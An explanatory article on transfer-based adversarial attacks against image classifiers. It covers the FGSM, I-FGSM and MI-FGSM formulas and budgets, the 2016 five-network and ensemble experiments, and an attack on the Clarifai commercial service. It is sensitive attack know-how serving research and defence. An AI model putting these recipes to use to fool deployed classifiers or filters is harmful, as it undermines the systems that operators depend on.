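# Momentum-based transfer attacks on image classifiers, and why targeted attacks rarely transfer

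## How gradient attacks on a classifier work and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong, usually in a way that no person would notice. For an image classifier, the alteration is a faint pattern added to the pixels. An attacker who can look inside the model can find such a pattern easily. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot look inside the target model, so they compute the pattern on a different model and submit the altered image to the target. This works surprisingly often when any wrong answer will do, but far less often when the attacker wants a particular one. From 2017 on, momentum methods roughly doubled the rate of arbitrary errors, but targeted attacks still transferred far less often.

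### Logits, softmax and loss

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number per class. In most of the work on transfer the classes are the 1,000 of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The number for a class is its logit. Logits can be of any size, including negative, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, then

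p(i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model does on an image x with true class y. For a single correct label it is just the negative logarithm of that label's probability, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write it:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

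The loss is 0.01 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

Training changes the model's weights to lower this loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. This derivative is how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker uses these derivatives to change the pixels in a direction that increases the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes this as "undoing training".

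### One step: FGSM

The simplest such attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their claim was that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose that is right, at least close to the image. Then a small change η to the pixels changes the loss by roughly the sum of each derivative gᵢ times the change to that pixel:

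J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

The attacker has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may change. There is no limit on how many pixels change. So the pixels do not compete for the budget, and the attacker can settle each one separately: raise it by the full ε if its derivative is positive, lower it by the full ε if its derivative is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

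x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Suppose an image has three pixels with values 120, 64 and 250 on a scale from 0 to 255. The model gives the true class a probability of 0.70, so the loss is 0.357, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels are 0.020, −0.005 and 0.001. With ε = 16, FGSM moves the pixels to 136, 48 and 266, then cuts the last value back to 255, the top of the scale. The linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by 16 × 0.020 + 16 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.405, which would lower the probability of the true class to about 0.47.

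The attack uses only the signs of the derivatives because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing a less sensitive pixel by less does not allow a larger change to any other pixel. If the changes were proportional to the gradient, with the first pixel again changing by 16, the second would change by only 4 and the third by 0.8, and the predicted rise would be smaller, at 0.341.

Small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output because an image contains so many values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Goodfellow and colleagues show the effect in a linear model: if there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and each input changes by at most ε, the output can shift by εmn, which grows with n. In their best-known example, changing pixel values by less than one hundredth of their range makes the network GoogLeNet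 classify a panda as a gibbon.

### Many steps: I-FGSM

The linear approximation gets worse the further the image moves. On ImageNet, FGSM leaves the attacked model with an error rate of about 63 to 69 percent for budgets from 2 to 32, according to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, and some of those are images the model would have got wrong anyway. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method:

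x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size. The clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the scale:

Clip{x′} = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

In the three-pixel example with α = 1.6, the first step gives 121.6, 62.4 and 251.6. If the derivative for the second pixel is positive at this new image, the next step returns that pixel to its original value of 64. FGSM would have moved it to 48, because it uses only the gradient at the original image.

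The ε part of the clipping matters only when the steps can add up to more than ε. Ten steps of 1.6 can't exceed 16, so clipping to ε = 16 has no effect on them. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues took twenty steps of 1 at ε = 16, which could change a pixel by 20 without clipping. They used no ε above 16 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all.

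For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class instead of the true one and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers that loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that, with enough steps, this almost always produces the desired class on the model that supplied the gradients. MI-FGSM, the momentum version, changes either attack only by using the sign of an accumulated sum of gradients instead of the sign of the latest gradient.

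### Surrogate, victim and two kinds of success

All of this needs gradients, and a company that runs a classifier has no reason to hand them out. The way round this is the one that Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow describe in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016): train a substitute for the same task, craft the images on that, and send them to the real thing. The model that supplies the gradients is the surrogate. The model the attacker wants to fool is the victim. In the strict version of this threat model, the attacker may not even query the victim while making the images. (Papernot and colleagues did use queries, 800 of them, to label training data for their substitutes, and fooled commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google on 96 and 89 percent of their images.)

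An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim predicts any class other than the true one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim predicts the class the attacker chose in advance. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images made on the surrogate that succeed on the victim. Untargeted and targeted attacks need separate transfer rates.

This share can be computed over all images or only over those that fooled the surrogate. The formulas in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) count all images, for both untargeted and targeted success. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the second option the prefiltered case. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues counted both ways, using a budget of 16 and two copies of the network Inception v3 that started from different random weights.

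| Attack on the surrogate | Victim's error rate, all images | Victim's error rate, only images that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52% | 56% |
| I-FGSM | 51% | 46% |
| I-FGSM towards the least likely class | 32% | 13% |

The attack in the last row aims for one particular class, but both columns count any error, so neither figure is a targeted transfer rate. Errors that the networks make without any attack explain the drop from 32 to 13 percent. These networks misclassify about 22 percent of unaltered ImageNet photographs. If the attack adds errors on 13 percent of the remaining 78 percent, the total comes to 32 percent. More than half of the errors in that total would therefore probably have occurred without the attack.

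The filter has the opposite effect on FGSM, raising its transfer rate, because FGSM often fails on its own surrogate and the filter removes those failures. The one-step attack therefore transfers clearly better than the iterative one with the filter (56 against 46), but about equally well without it (52 against 51).

The right set of images to count depends on the question. If an attacker tests images on the surrogate and sends only those that fool it, the success rate should cover only those images. If the attacker sends every image, the rate should cover them all. For studying transfer itself, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a good case for counting only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that then fooled the surrogate. In the targeted version, the surrogate must have given the target class. Without this filter, the rate also depends on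 how accurate both models are and how strong the attack is on the surrogate, so rates from different settings are hard to compare. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) takes a middle approach and counts the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack, whether or not they fooled the surrogate.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) avoided most of the problem by choosing 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly. Their iterative attacks fool the surrogate nearly every time, so the different counts are almost the same.

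### 999 answers against one

Untargeted attacks are more likely than targeted attacks to succeed by chance. With 1,000 classes, 999 outputs count as untargeted success and only one counts as targeted success, so a victim model that picked classes at random would produce success rates of 99.9 percent untargeted and 0.1 percent targeted.

Some of the 999 wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may only swap one for the other. A targeted attack may have to make the classifier label the dog as an airplane.

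This alone cannot account for the size of the difference. The surrogate has the same 1,000 classes as the victim, and a targeted attack on the surrogate almost always succeeds. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made images on the network ResNet-50 with Po+Trip, a targeted attack with a specially designed loss. ResNet-50 gave the target class for 100 percent of the images, but VGG-16, another network for the same classes, gave it for 5 percent. Five percent is still about fifty times the random rate, so a little of the push towards the target transfers. The reason most of it doesn't must lie in how the two models differ.

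### The usual test bed

Most experiments since 2017 use the same images, which come from a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. According to Kurakin and colleagues' account of the competition, the organisers wanted photographs that fit the ImageNet classes but had never been in a public dataset, so that entrants could reuse existing classifiers without having tuned anything to the test images. A trained classifier proposed the labels and people checked them. Entrants got 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept 5,000 secret for the final. Averaged over all the defences, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 out of 1 and the best targeted entry 0.40. The 0.40 probably overstates how well targeted attacks transfer, because the winning team, Dong and colleagues, had seen no transfer in their targeted attacks and simply attacked models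 in common use, presumably hoping that some defences relied on them.

The "ImageNet-compatible" dataset has 1,000 images, each with a true label and an assigned target class. Wang and colleagues use it with the now-standard settings of ε = 16, a step size of 1.6, and ten steps for untargeted attacks or 300 for most targeted ones. The surrogate is usually ResNet-50. Their ordinary models are four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and four vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. They count success over all images.

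*SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a method for having people judge adversarial images, criticizes the set because some of its pictures carry watermarks or look edited even before an attack. It also argues that the victim model should classify the clean pictures easily, because otherwise attackers get successes "for free".

That last concern is most serious for adversarially trained victims, which most test beds also include. Adversarial training means making adversarial images during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in every training batch with adversarial versions computed on the current network. Accuracy on one-step adversarial images at ε = 16 rose from 30 to 74 percent. The same network got only 1.5 percent right against a many-step attack, so robustness depends heavily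 on which attacks a model trained against. The robust victims that Dong and colleagues used had also trained on adversarial images from other models, which prepares them for transfer attacks in particular.

The adversarially trained victim of Wang and colleagues uses the method of *Fast is better than free* (2020), in which Wong, Rice and Kolter trained their ImageNet models for budgets of 2 and 4. The test attacks it with a budget of 16, yet its untargeted error rate barely varies between attacks: 40.0 percent under FGSM, 39.7 under I-FGSM and 40.6 under MI-FGSM. The same attacks give 54.6, 36.5 and 57.9 percent on VGG-16. Because the victim's error rate hardly changes with the strength of the attack, it probably consists mostly of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Such mistakes hardly ever land on the assigned class, so they add almost nothing to the targeted rates, which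 are 0.3 percent or less for all but one of the attacks on this victim.

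## The five-model experiment of 2016: errors transfer, chosen labels do not

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first study to test whether a chosen label transfers between ImageNet networks along with the error. Earlier studies of transfer had mostly used small datasets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. On ImageNet, errors transferred easily, but chosen labels almost never did unless the attacker used several surrogates at once.

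### Five networks and 100 photographs

The five networks were ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 (one design with 50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All are convolutional networks from 2014 or 2015, and they classify 68 to 75 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. Liu and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random from those that all five classify correctly. For each photograph, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one, which rules out easy successes between similar classes such as husky and malamute. For example, the target for a broom was a jacamar, a tropical bird, and the target for a water buffalo was a rugby ball.

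Their main attack changed the image over 100 steps using Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks, rather than I-FGSM. The untargeted version minimises −log(1 − p(y | x)), which falls as the true class y becomes less probable. The targeted version minimises the ordinary cross-entropy for the target label. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so this attack already used a kind of momentum a year before MI-FGSM.

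There was also no cap on the change to a single pixel. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the whole change afterwards, as a root mean square deviation:

RMSD = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and N is the number of pixel values. Under the usual budget of ε = 16, no value can change by more than 16, so the RMSD cannot exceed 16. The images in the main experiment had an average RMSD of about 23.

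The images needed changes of that size to fool the other networks. With a much lower learning rate, Adam found images with an RMSD of only 1.2 to 1.6 that fooled the surrogate every time, but the other networks still classified 84 to 100 percent of them correctly.

### 80 percent against 1.5 percent

At an RMSD of about 23, both untargeted and targeted attacks always worked on the surrogate. The other networks misclassified 61 to 95 percent of the untargeted images, but gave the target label to only 0 to 4 percent of the targeted ones. Each cell in the table lists the victim's error rate on untargeted images, then the share of targeted images it put in the target class, both in percent.

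| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | – | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | – | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | – | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | – |

Averaged over the 20 pairs of models, errors transferred about 80 percent of the time and chosen labels about 1.5 percent. Each pair's rate is based on 100 images, so the differences between the targeted rates mean very little, because a true rate of 2 percent could easily be measured as 0 or 4. The targeted average is more reliable, and it is about fifteen times the random rate.

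Some of the 80 percent comes from the sheer size of the changes. Liu and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise with an RMSD of 23.6 to the same photographs, and this alone caused errors on 14 percent of them in ResNet-101 and 33 percent in GoogLeNet. The attack does far more damage than the noise, but the untargeted rates would be lower under today's budget. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16 the table has 79 percent, whereas Wang and colleagues got 58 percent for that pair with MI-FGSM at ε = 16. (The attacks and images differ too, so the budget need not account for all of that.)

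Larger distortions did not raise the targeted rates. When Liu and colleagues increased the learning rate until the RMSD reached about 31, the targeted rates ranged from 0 to 5 percent and the average stayed at 1.5 percent. Even when a success meant only that the target was among the victim's five most probable labels, the best pair reached just 10 percent. The large distortions are a reason to distrust the untargeted figures as a guide to smaller budgets, but they make the failure of the targeted attack more convincing.

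The 2016 experiment is limited evidence because it used only a hundred images and five networks of similar age. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison with 1,000 images and 18 ImageNet networks, which give 306 pairs of surrogate and victim. Untargeted attacks again transferred far better than targeted ones, even though the researchers counted a targeted attack as successful whenever the target was in the victim's top five predictions. Their I-FGSM budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 of the pixel range, or roughly 25 to 76 on a 0 to 255 scale. The finding therefore holds for many more networks and images, but this test doesn't show whether it holds for small perturbations.

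### Gradients at right angles

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the directions of the networks' gradients. If two networks' gradients at an image point the same way, a step that raises one network's loss should also raise the other's. For each image, they scaled each network's gradient to length 1 and computed the dot product for every pair of networks. This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

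Averaged over the images, the cosine was 0.03 to 0.04 between two ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and any other network, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and any ResNet, which means the angles were about 88 to 89 degrees. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier explanation that attacks transfer because perturbations line up closely with the models' weights. The evidence for that earlier explanation had come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes.

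These average cosines are small, but they are all positive and several times larger than is typical for random directions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. With so many pixels, even a small cosine can mean a noticeable rise in the victim's loss.

Newer measurements look similar. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found an average cosine of 0.024 between surrogates and victims when they attacked a group of surrogates with momentum. In *FlyHack* (2026), a study mainly of simulated fly vision, small convolutional networks had an average cosine of −0.08, and half of the attacks still transferred between them. The transfer result is very weak evidence because it is based on only 24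 outcomes.

Some of the near-orthogonality may be local noise. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged the surrogate's gradient over many noisy copies of an image and found that the average had a higher cosine similarity to the victim's gradient than the raw gradient did. The raw gradient describes the slope only at a single point, which the attack soon leaves.

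The 2016 measurement has a more basic problem as an explanation of the gap. If gradients are at right angles, transfer of any kind should be poor, yet errors transferred 80 percent of the time. The measurement also gives only one cosine per pair of networks, so it can't show whether gradients *towards a chosen class* agree less than gradients *away from the true one*, as the explanation would require.

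### Boundaries in the same place

The decision boundaries better explain the untargeted half of the result. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of all images where a network's label changes. That space has 150,528 dimensions and can't be drawn, so Liu and colleagues examined a plane through it. The plane contained a photograph of an anemone fish and extended from it in two perpendicular directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and the other random. They recorded the label that each of the five networks gave at every point on the plane.

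All five networks give the correct label to a patch of images around the original photograph, and the patches have nearly the same outline. They are narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even in the other four networks. An image moved along this gradient to slightly past the edge of VGG-16's patch has probably left the other four patches too.

VGG-16's patch of correct labels has a small hole where the network gives a wrong label. The other networks have no hole there. An attack that minimizes the change to an image may well end up in such a hole, which would explain why the images with an RMSD below 2 did not transfer.

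This is one photograph and one slice, but *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* supports it with distances averaged over many images. For two neural networks trained on MNIST, the average straight-line distance from the image to the first network's boundary was 1.64 in the adversarial direction. The second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first. The attack moved images by 5, far enough to cross both. The paper covers only untargeted attacks, on digits and malware detection.

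Similar decision boundaries can't fully explain transfer, even for untargeted attacks, because transfer between two models is often much stronger one way than the other. Using I-FGSM with a budget of 15, Wu and colleagues fooled VGG-13 with 58.7 percent of the images they had made on DenseNet-121, but only 15.9 percent transferred the other way. They point out that the similarity between two models is the same whichever one is the surrogate, so it can't explain the difference. The 2016 table shows the same asymmetry, with 89 percent transfer from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet and 61 percent in reverse. A surrogate evidently has to supply a good perturbation direction as well as have its boundary in a similar place to the target's.

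*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) raises another objection. If two networks had similar boundaries, we would expect them to give the altered image the same label, not just to both be wrong. For the 2016 networks, the answer seems to be that the boundaries are most similar at the edge of the true class and less similar beyond it. Far from the anemone fish, the five networks divide the plane differently, and the three ResNets also differ from one another.

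The similarity extends some way past the edge. In the same plot, the first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient is "orange" for all three ResNets. Across all the untargeted images made on VGG-16, when two networks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 13 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the pair, which is high given 999 possible wrong labels. Some labels recur often, especially "jigsaw puzzle", perhaps because the perturbation looks like a busy texture, but this explains little of the agreement between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. When both were wrong, they gave the same label 17 percent of the time. If their wrong labels had been independent, the most common ones, at the frequencies Liu and colleagues list, would have produced a match only about 2 percent of the time.

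So networks partly share the errors that lie nearest to an image, and an untargeted attack can use whichever of these is closest. A targeted attack has to reach a class chosen because it is far away, in a part of the space where the networks have less in common. This seems the most plausible reading of the 2016 results, although Liu and colleagues did not compare near targets with distant ones.

Liu and colleagues counted the labels each model gave across the whole plane: 9 for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. For each model, at least 979 of the 1,000 classes never appear, so no attack that stays in this plane can reach them. That helps explain why a single gradient step hardly ever produces a chosen label, even on the surrogate. With one-step attacks, Liu and colleagues produced the chosen label on the surrogate 0 to 1 percent of the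 time, and Su and colleagues had success rates under 3 percent on all 18 of their networks.

The label count shows why a chosen class is hard to find, but it doesn't explain why the iterative attack fails to transfer. That attack computes a fresh gradient at each of its 100 steps, so it isn't confined to the plane, and it reached the target class on the surrogate every time. Some other factor must keep other networks from assigning the target class to the same images.

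### Attacking four networks at once

If a perturbation puts an image in the target class of several different networks, it may depend less on the quirks of any one of them. Liu and colleagues tried this by holding out each of the five networks in turn as the victim and using the other four as surrogates. They averaged the surrogates' probabilities for the target class y* and minimised

−log( Σₖ αₖ pₖ(y* | x′) )

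where pₖ is the probability from network k and each weight αₖ is 1/4.

The average probability of the target can be fairly high even when some networks give it a very low one. Suppose two of the four networks give the target a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.01. The average is 0.455 and the loss is 0.79. Doubling one of the low values to 0.02 raises the average by only 0.0025, so minimizing the loss does little to raise the low probabilities directly. Liu and colleagues mention this limitation because the targeted images did not always work even on the surrogates, where success ranged from 63 to 99 percent.

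In practice they softened the problem. They computed a separate Adam update for each network and added the four together. Adam rescales the gradients it receives, so a network with weak gradients gets more influence than the formula alone would give it. (Dong and colleagues later averaged the logits instead.)

The images had an RMSD of about 30, compared with 23 in the main single-surrogate test, so it is fairer to compare them with single-surrogate images that have an RMSD of 31. The table shows the most successful single surrogate for each victim.

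| Held-out victim | Target label, best single surrogate (RMSD about 31) | Target label, four surrogates (RMSD about 30) | Target in the victim's top five, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% |

The extra distortion doesn't explain the difference. Neither does the small sample of 100 images per row, since the smallest rate in the third column is more than twice the largest in the second. Untargeted images made on four surrogates did even better. The held-out network classified between 0 and 6 percent of them correctly, even though their RMSD was only about 17.

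A compromise between four networks' gradients can work against all four networks even when those gradients are nearly at right angles. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of two networks, f and g, whose gradients are exactly at right angles. To a first approximation, a step along f's gradient has no effect on g. A step along the average of the two gradients affects both networks but is less efficient, lowering each network's confidence in the true class by half as much as a step along that network's own gradient would.

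If four gradients of length 1 are at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, an angle of 60 degrees. The combined gradient would be almost orthogonal to each member's, as Liu and colleagues suggested, only if some members' gradients were much longer than others. If a fifth network's gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with each of the four, its cosine with the sum is 4 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.04, twice its cosine with a single surrogate's gradient. This gain covers only the first step, and it seems small next to a jump from 2 percent to 40.

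Liu and colleagues drew a second slice through the image space for the anemone fish, along the direction of a targeted perturbation that they had made without ResNet-101. The four surrogates have large regions with the target label, and these regions overlap well. ResNet-101 also has such a region, much smaller but with nearly the same centre. This suggests that a targeted attack can reach the victim's target class but has to hit a small area. An image that has only just entered the target region of one surrogate would probably miss that area, while an image optimised to receive the target label from all four surrogates ends up nearer to the common centre. This evidence again comes from a single photograph, and the next comparison shows that the attack had a good chance of succeeding on it.

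The attack succeeded most often against the three ResNets, each of which was attacked with an ensemble that included the other two. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relative among their surrogates, and the success rates against them were 24 and 11 percent. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the ensemble attack with other networks and a budget of 20. With ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates, the target label transferred to ResNet-152 for 11.6 percent of the images but to VGG-16 for only 2.6 percent. With an ensemble of five that included VGG-11 and VGG-13, the rate on VGG-16 rose to 42.1 percent. The ensemble attack therefore works at a smaller distortion than in 2016, but its best results depend on the attacker having a model similar to the victim.

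### A commercial classifier

An outside attacker usually doesn't know what the victim model resembles. To test that situation, Liu and colleagues sent 400 of their images to Clarifai.com, a company that sells image classification, without knowing its model or training data. Clarifai has its own vocabulary and returns several tags per image, so an exact match with an ImageNet label was rarely possible. Liu and colleagues judged for themselves whether the tags fitted.

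Half of the images came from untargeted attacks, and most of those misled the service. The other half were targeted, with 100 made on VGG-16 alone and 100 on an ensemble of all the networks except ResNet-152. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16, 57 percent got tags unrelated to their true content, but only 2 percent got tags close to the target. For those made on the ensemble, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. These results suggest that targeted images can often cause errors in a model they were not made on, but rarely the error the attacker wanted.

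Some images received tags close to their target labels. A rose hip meant to become a stupa, a Buddhist shrine, received the tags "Buddha", "gold" and "temple", and a viaduct meant to become a window screen received "window" and "wall". Other near misses are more debatable. A water buffalo meant to become a rugby ball received "pastime", "print", "illustration" and "art".

The 18 percent is a rough figure, because Liu and colleagues used no independent judges and did not count how often unrelated tags would seem to fit a target by accident. A difference of 18 to 2 in two sets of 100 is too large to be luck, but the ensemble images were also more distorted, with an RMSD of about 31 against 24. Liu and colleagues did not send Clarifai any single-surrogate images with the larger distortion. On their own five networks, at least, extra distortion had not improved targeted transfer from a single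 surrogate.

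## Momentum added to the iterative attack, 2017

The high untargeted rates of 2016 came from heavily distorted images. Under the usual budget of 16, FGSM often fails to fool even its own surrogate. I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate but usually transfers less well than FGSM. In 2017 Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM, roughly doubling its untargeted transfer rate without weakening it on the surrogate.

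### More steps, less transfer

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3 percent of the images and Inception v4 on 28.2 percent. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time, but Inception v4 only 22.8 percent of the time. The transfer rate fell gradually as Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten. Su and colleagues also found that fewer steps usually transferred better among their 18 networks. However, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in two of the 12 pairs of ordinary networks that Dong and colleagues tested.

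This is puzzling because the extra steps raise the surrogate's loss further. If networks have similar decision boundaries near an image, the victim's loss should rise too.

Dong and colleagues explained the pattern by comparing it to underfitting and overfitting in model training. A model underfits when it is too crude to capture its training data, and overfits when it learns accidental details of that data that don't hold elsewhere. In their account, FGSM underfits the surrogate because it relies on the slope at the original image, which is a poor guide 16 units away. I-FGSM overfits because it takes the direction that looks best on the surrogate at each step, and can end up on a peak of the loss that no other network has. The hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's region of correct labels, which the other four networks lacked, fits this description.

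Making an adversarial image is like training a model, with the surrogate models as the training data and the victim model as the new data. Momentum and more training data both tend to help a model generalise, so momentum and more surrogates might help an image transfer. "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" tested both methods.

### The algorithm line by line

Boris Polyak introduced momentum in 1964 as a way to speed up iterative optimisation. The method moves along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone, much as a heavy ball rolls on over small bumps. MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, begins by dividing the budget ε evenly among T steps and setting the running sum g to zero:

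α = ε / T,  g₀ = 0,  x₀ = x

With steps this small, the attack needs no clipping to the budget, only to the pixel scale. It then repeats two lines T times. The first updates the running sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Dividing by it gives every gradient the same total size before it is added to the sum. Dong and colleagues did this because they noticed that gradients vary a great deal in size from step to step, and they remark that any other measure of length would do. Such variation is expected with the cross-entropy loss, because its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is p(y | x) − 1, which goes from −0.01 to −0.99 as the attack pushes the probability of the true class from 0.99 down to 0.01. Without the division, late gradients could easily outweigh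 early ones.

The second line moves the image:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. After three steps, the sum is μ² times the first normalised gradient, plus μ times the second, plus the third. When μ = 0, only the latest gradient remains and the method is I-FGSM, while μ = 1 weights all the normalised gradients equally.

For a targeted attack, the loss is that of the target class y*, and the step goes downhill:

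gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

(The published formula has J instead of ∇ₓJ above the fraction line. This must be a misprint, since J is a single number and g has one entry per pixel value.)

There is also a version for attackers whose budget limits the overall length of the change, the L2 norm, instead of the change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In this version the running sum keeps its proportions and only its length is fixed:

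xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

### Two pixels, four steps

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 16, and the attack takes four steps of 4 with μ = 1. The four normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.2).

| Step | Normalised gradient | Change so far, I-FGSM | Running sum g | Change so far, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) |
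| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (8, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (12, 4) | (1.9, 0.5) | (12, 12) |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.2) | (16, 0) | (2.7, 0.3) | (16, 16) |

The first pixel's derivative is always positive, so both attacks raise that pixel by the full 16. The second pixel's derivative keeps changing sign. I-FGSM raises and lowers that pixel in turn and ends where it began. In MI-FGSM the positive values outweigh the negative ones in the running sum, so the pixel goes up every time. (In a real attack the two methods would see different gradients from the third step on, because by then they have different images. The example uses the same ones for both to keep the arithmetic simple.)

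Dong and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why momentum helps transfer, and the example illustrates both. The first is that momentum makes the step direction steadier. The second pixel's derivative is positive at the original image and negative after the first step, which suggests that the surrogate's loss peaks somewhere in between. I-FGSM steps back and forth across this peak, while MI-FGSM continues past it. If other networks don't share the peak, moving past it should help the attack work against them.

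The other explanation is that MI-FGSM's perturbation is larger. Both attacks stay within the budget of 16, but I-FGSM leaves the second pixel unchanged. Its root mean square change is √((16² + 0²) / 2) = 11.3, against 16 for MI-FGSM. A larger change might do more harm to any network, whether or not the attack has escaped a poor local maximum.

### Untargeted results

The main experiment used four normally trained networks as surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The victims were those four plus three adversarially trained networks. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both ran for ten steps. Each cell in the table lists the victim's percentage error rate, first without momentum and then with it.

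| Surrogate | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | – | 22.8 / 48.8 | 19.9 / 48.0 | 16.2 / 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 35.8 / 65.6 | – | 24.7 / 54.9 | 19.3 / 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 37.8 / 69.8 | 20.8 / 62.1 | – | 22.8 / 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.7 / 53.6 | 22.7 / 48.9 | 21.2 / 44.7 | – |

Adding momentum raised the iterative attack's average transfer success rate from 24 to 52 percent, compared with 29 percent for FGSM. It did not reduce success on the surrogates, where the iterative attacks with and without momentum both succeeded at least 98.5 percent of the time.

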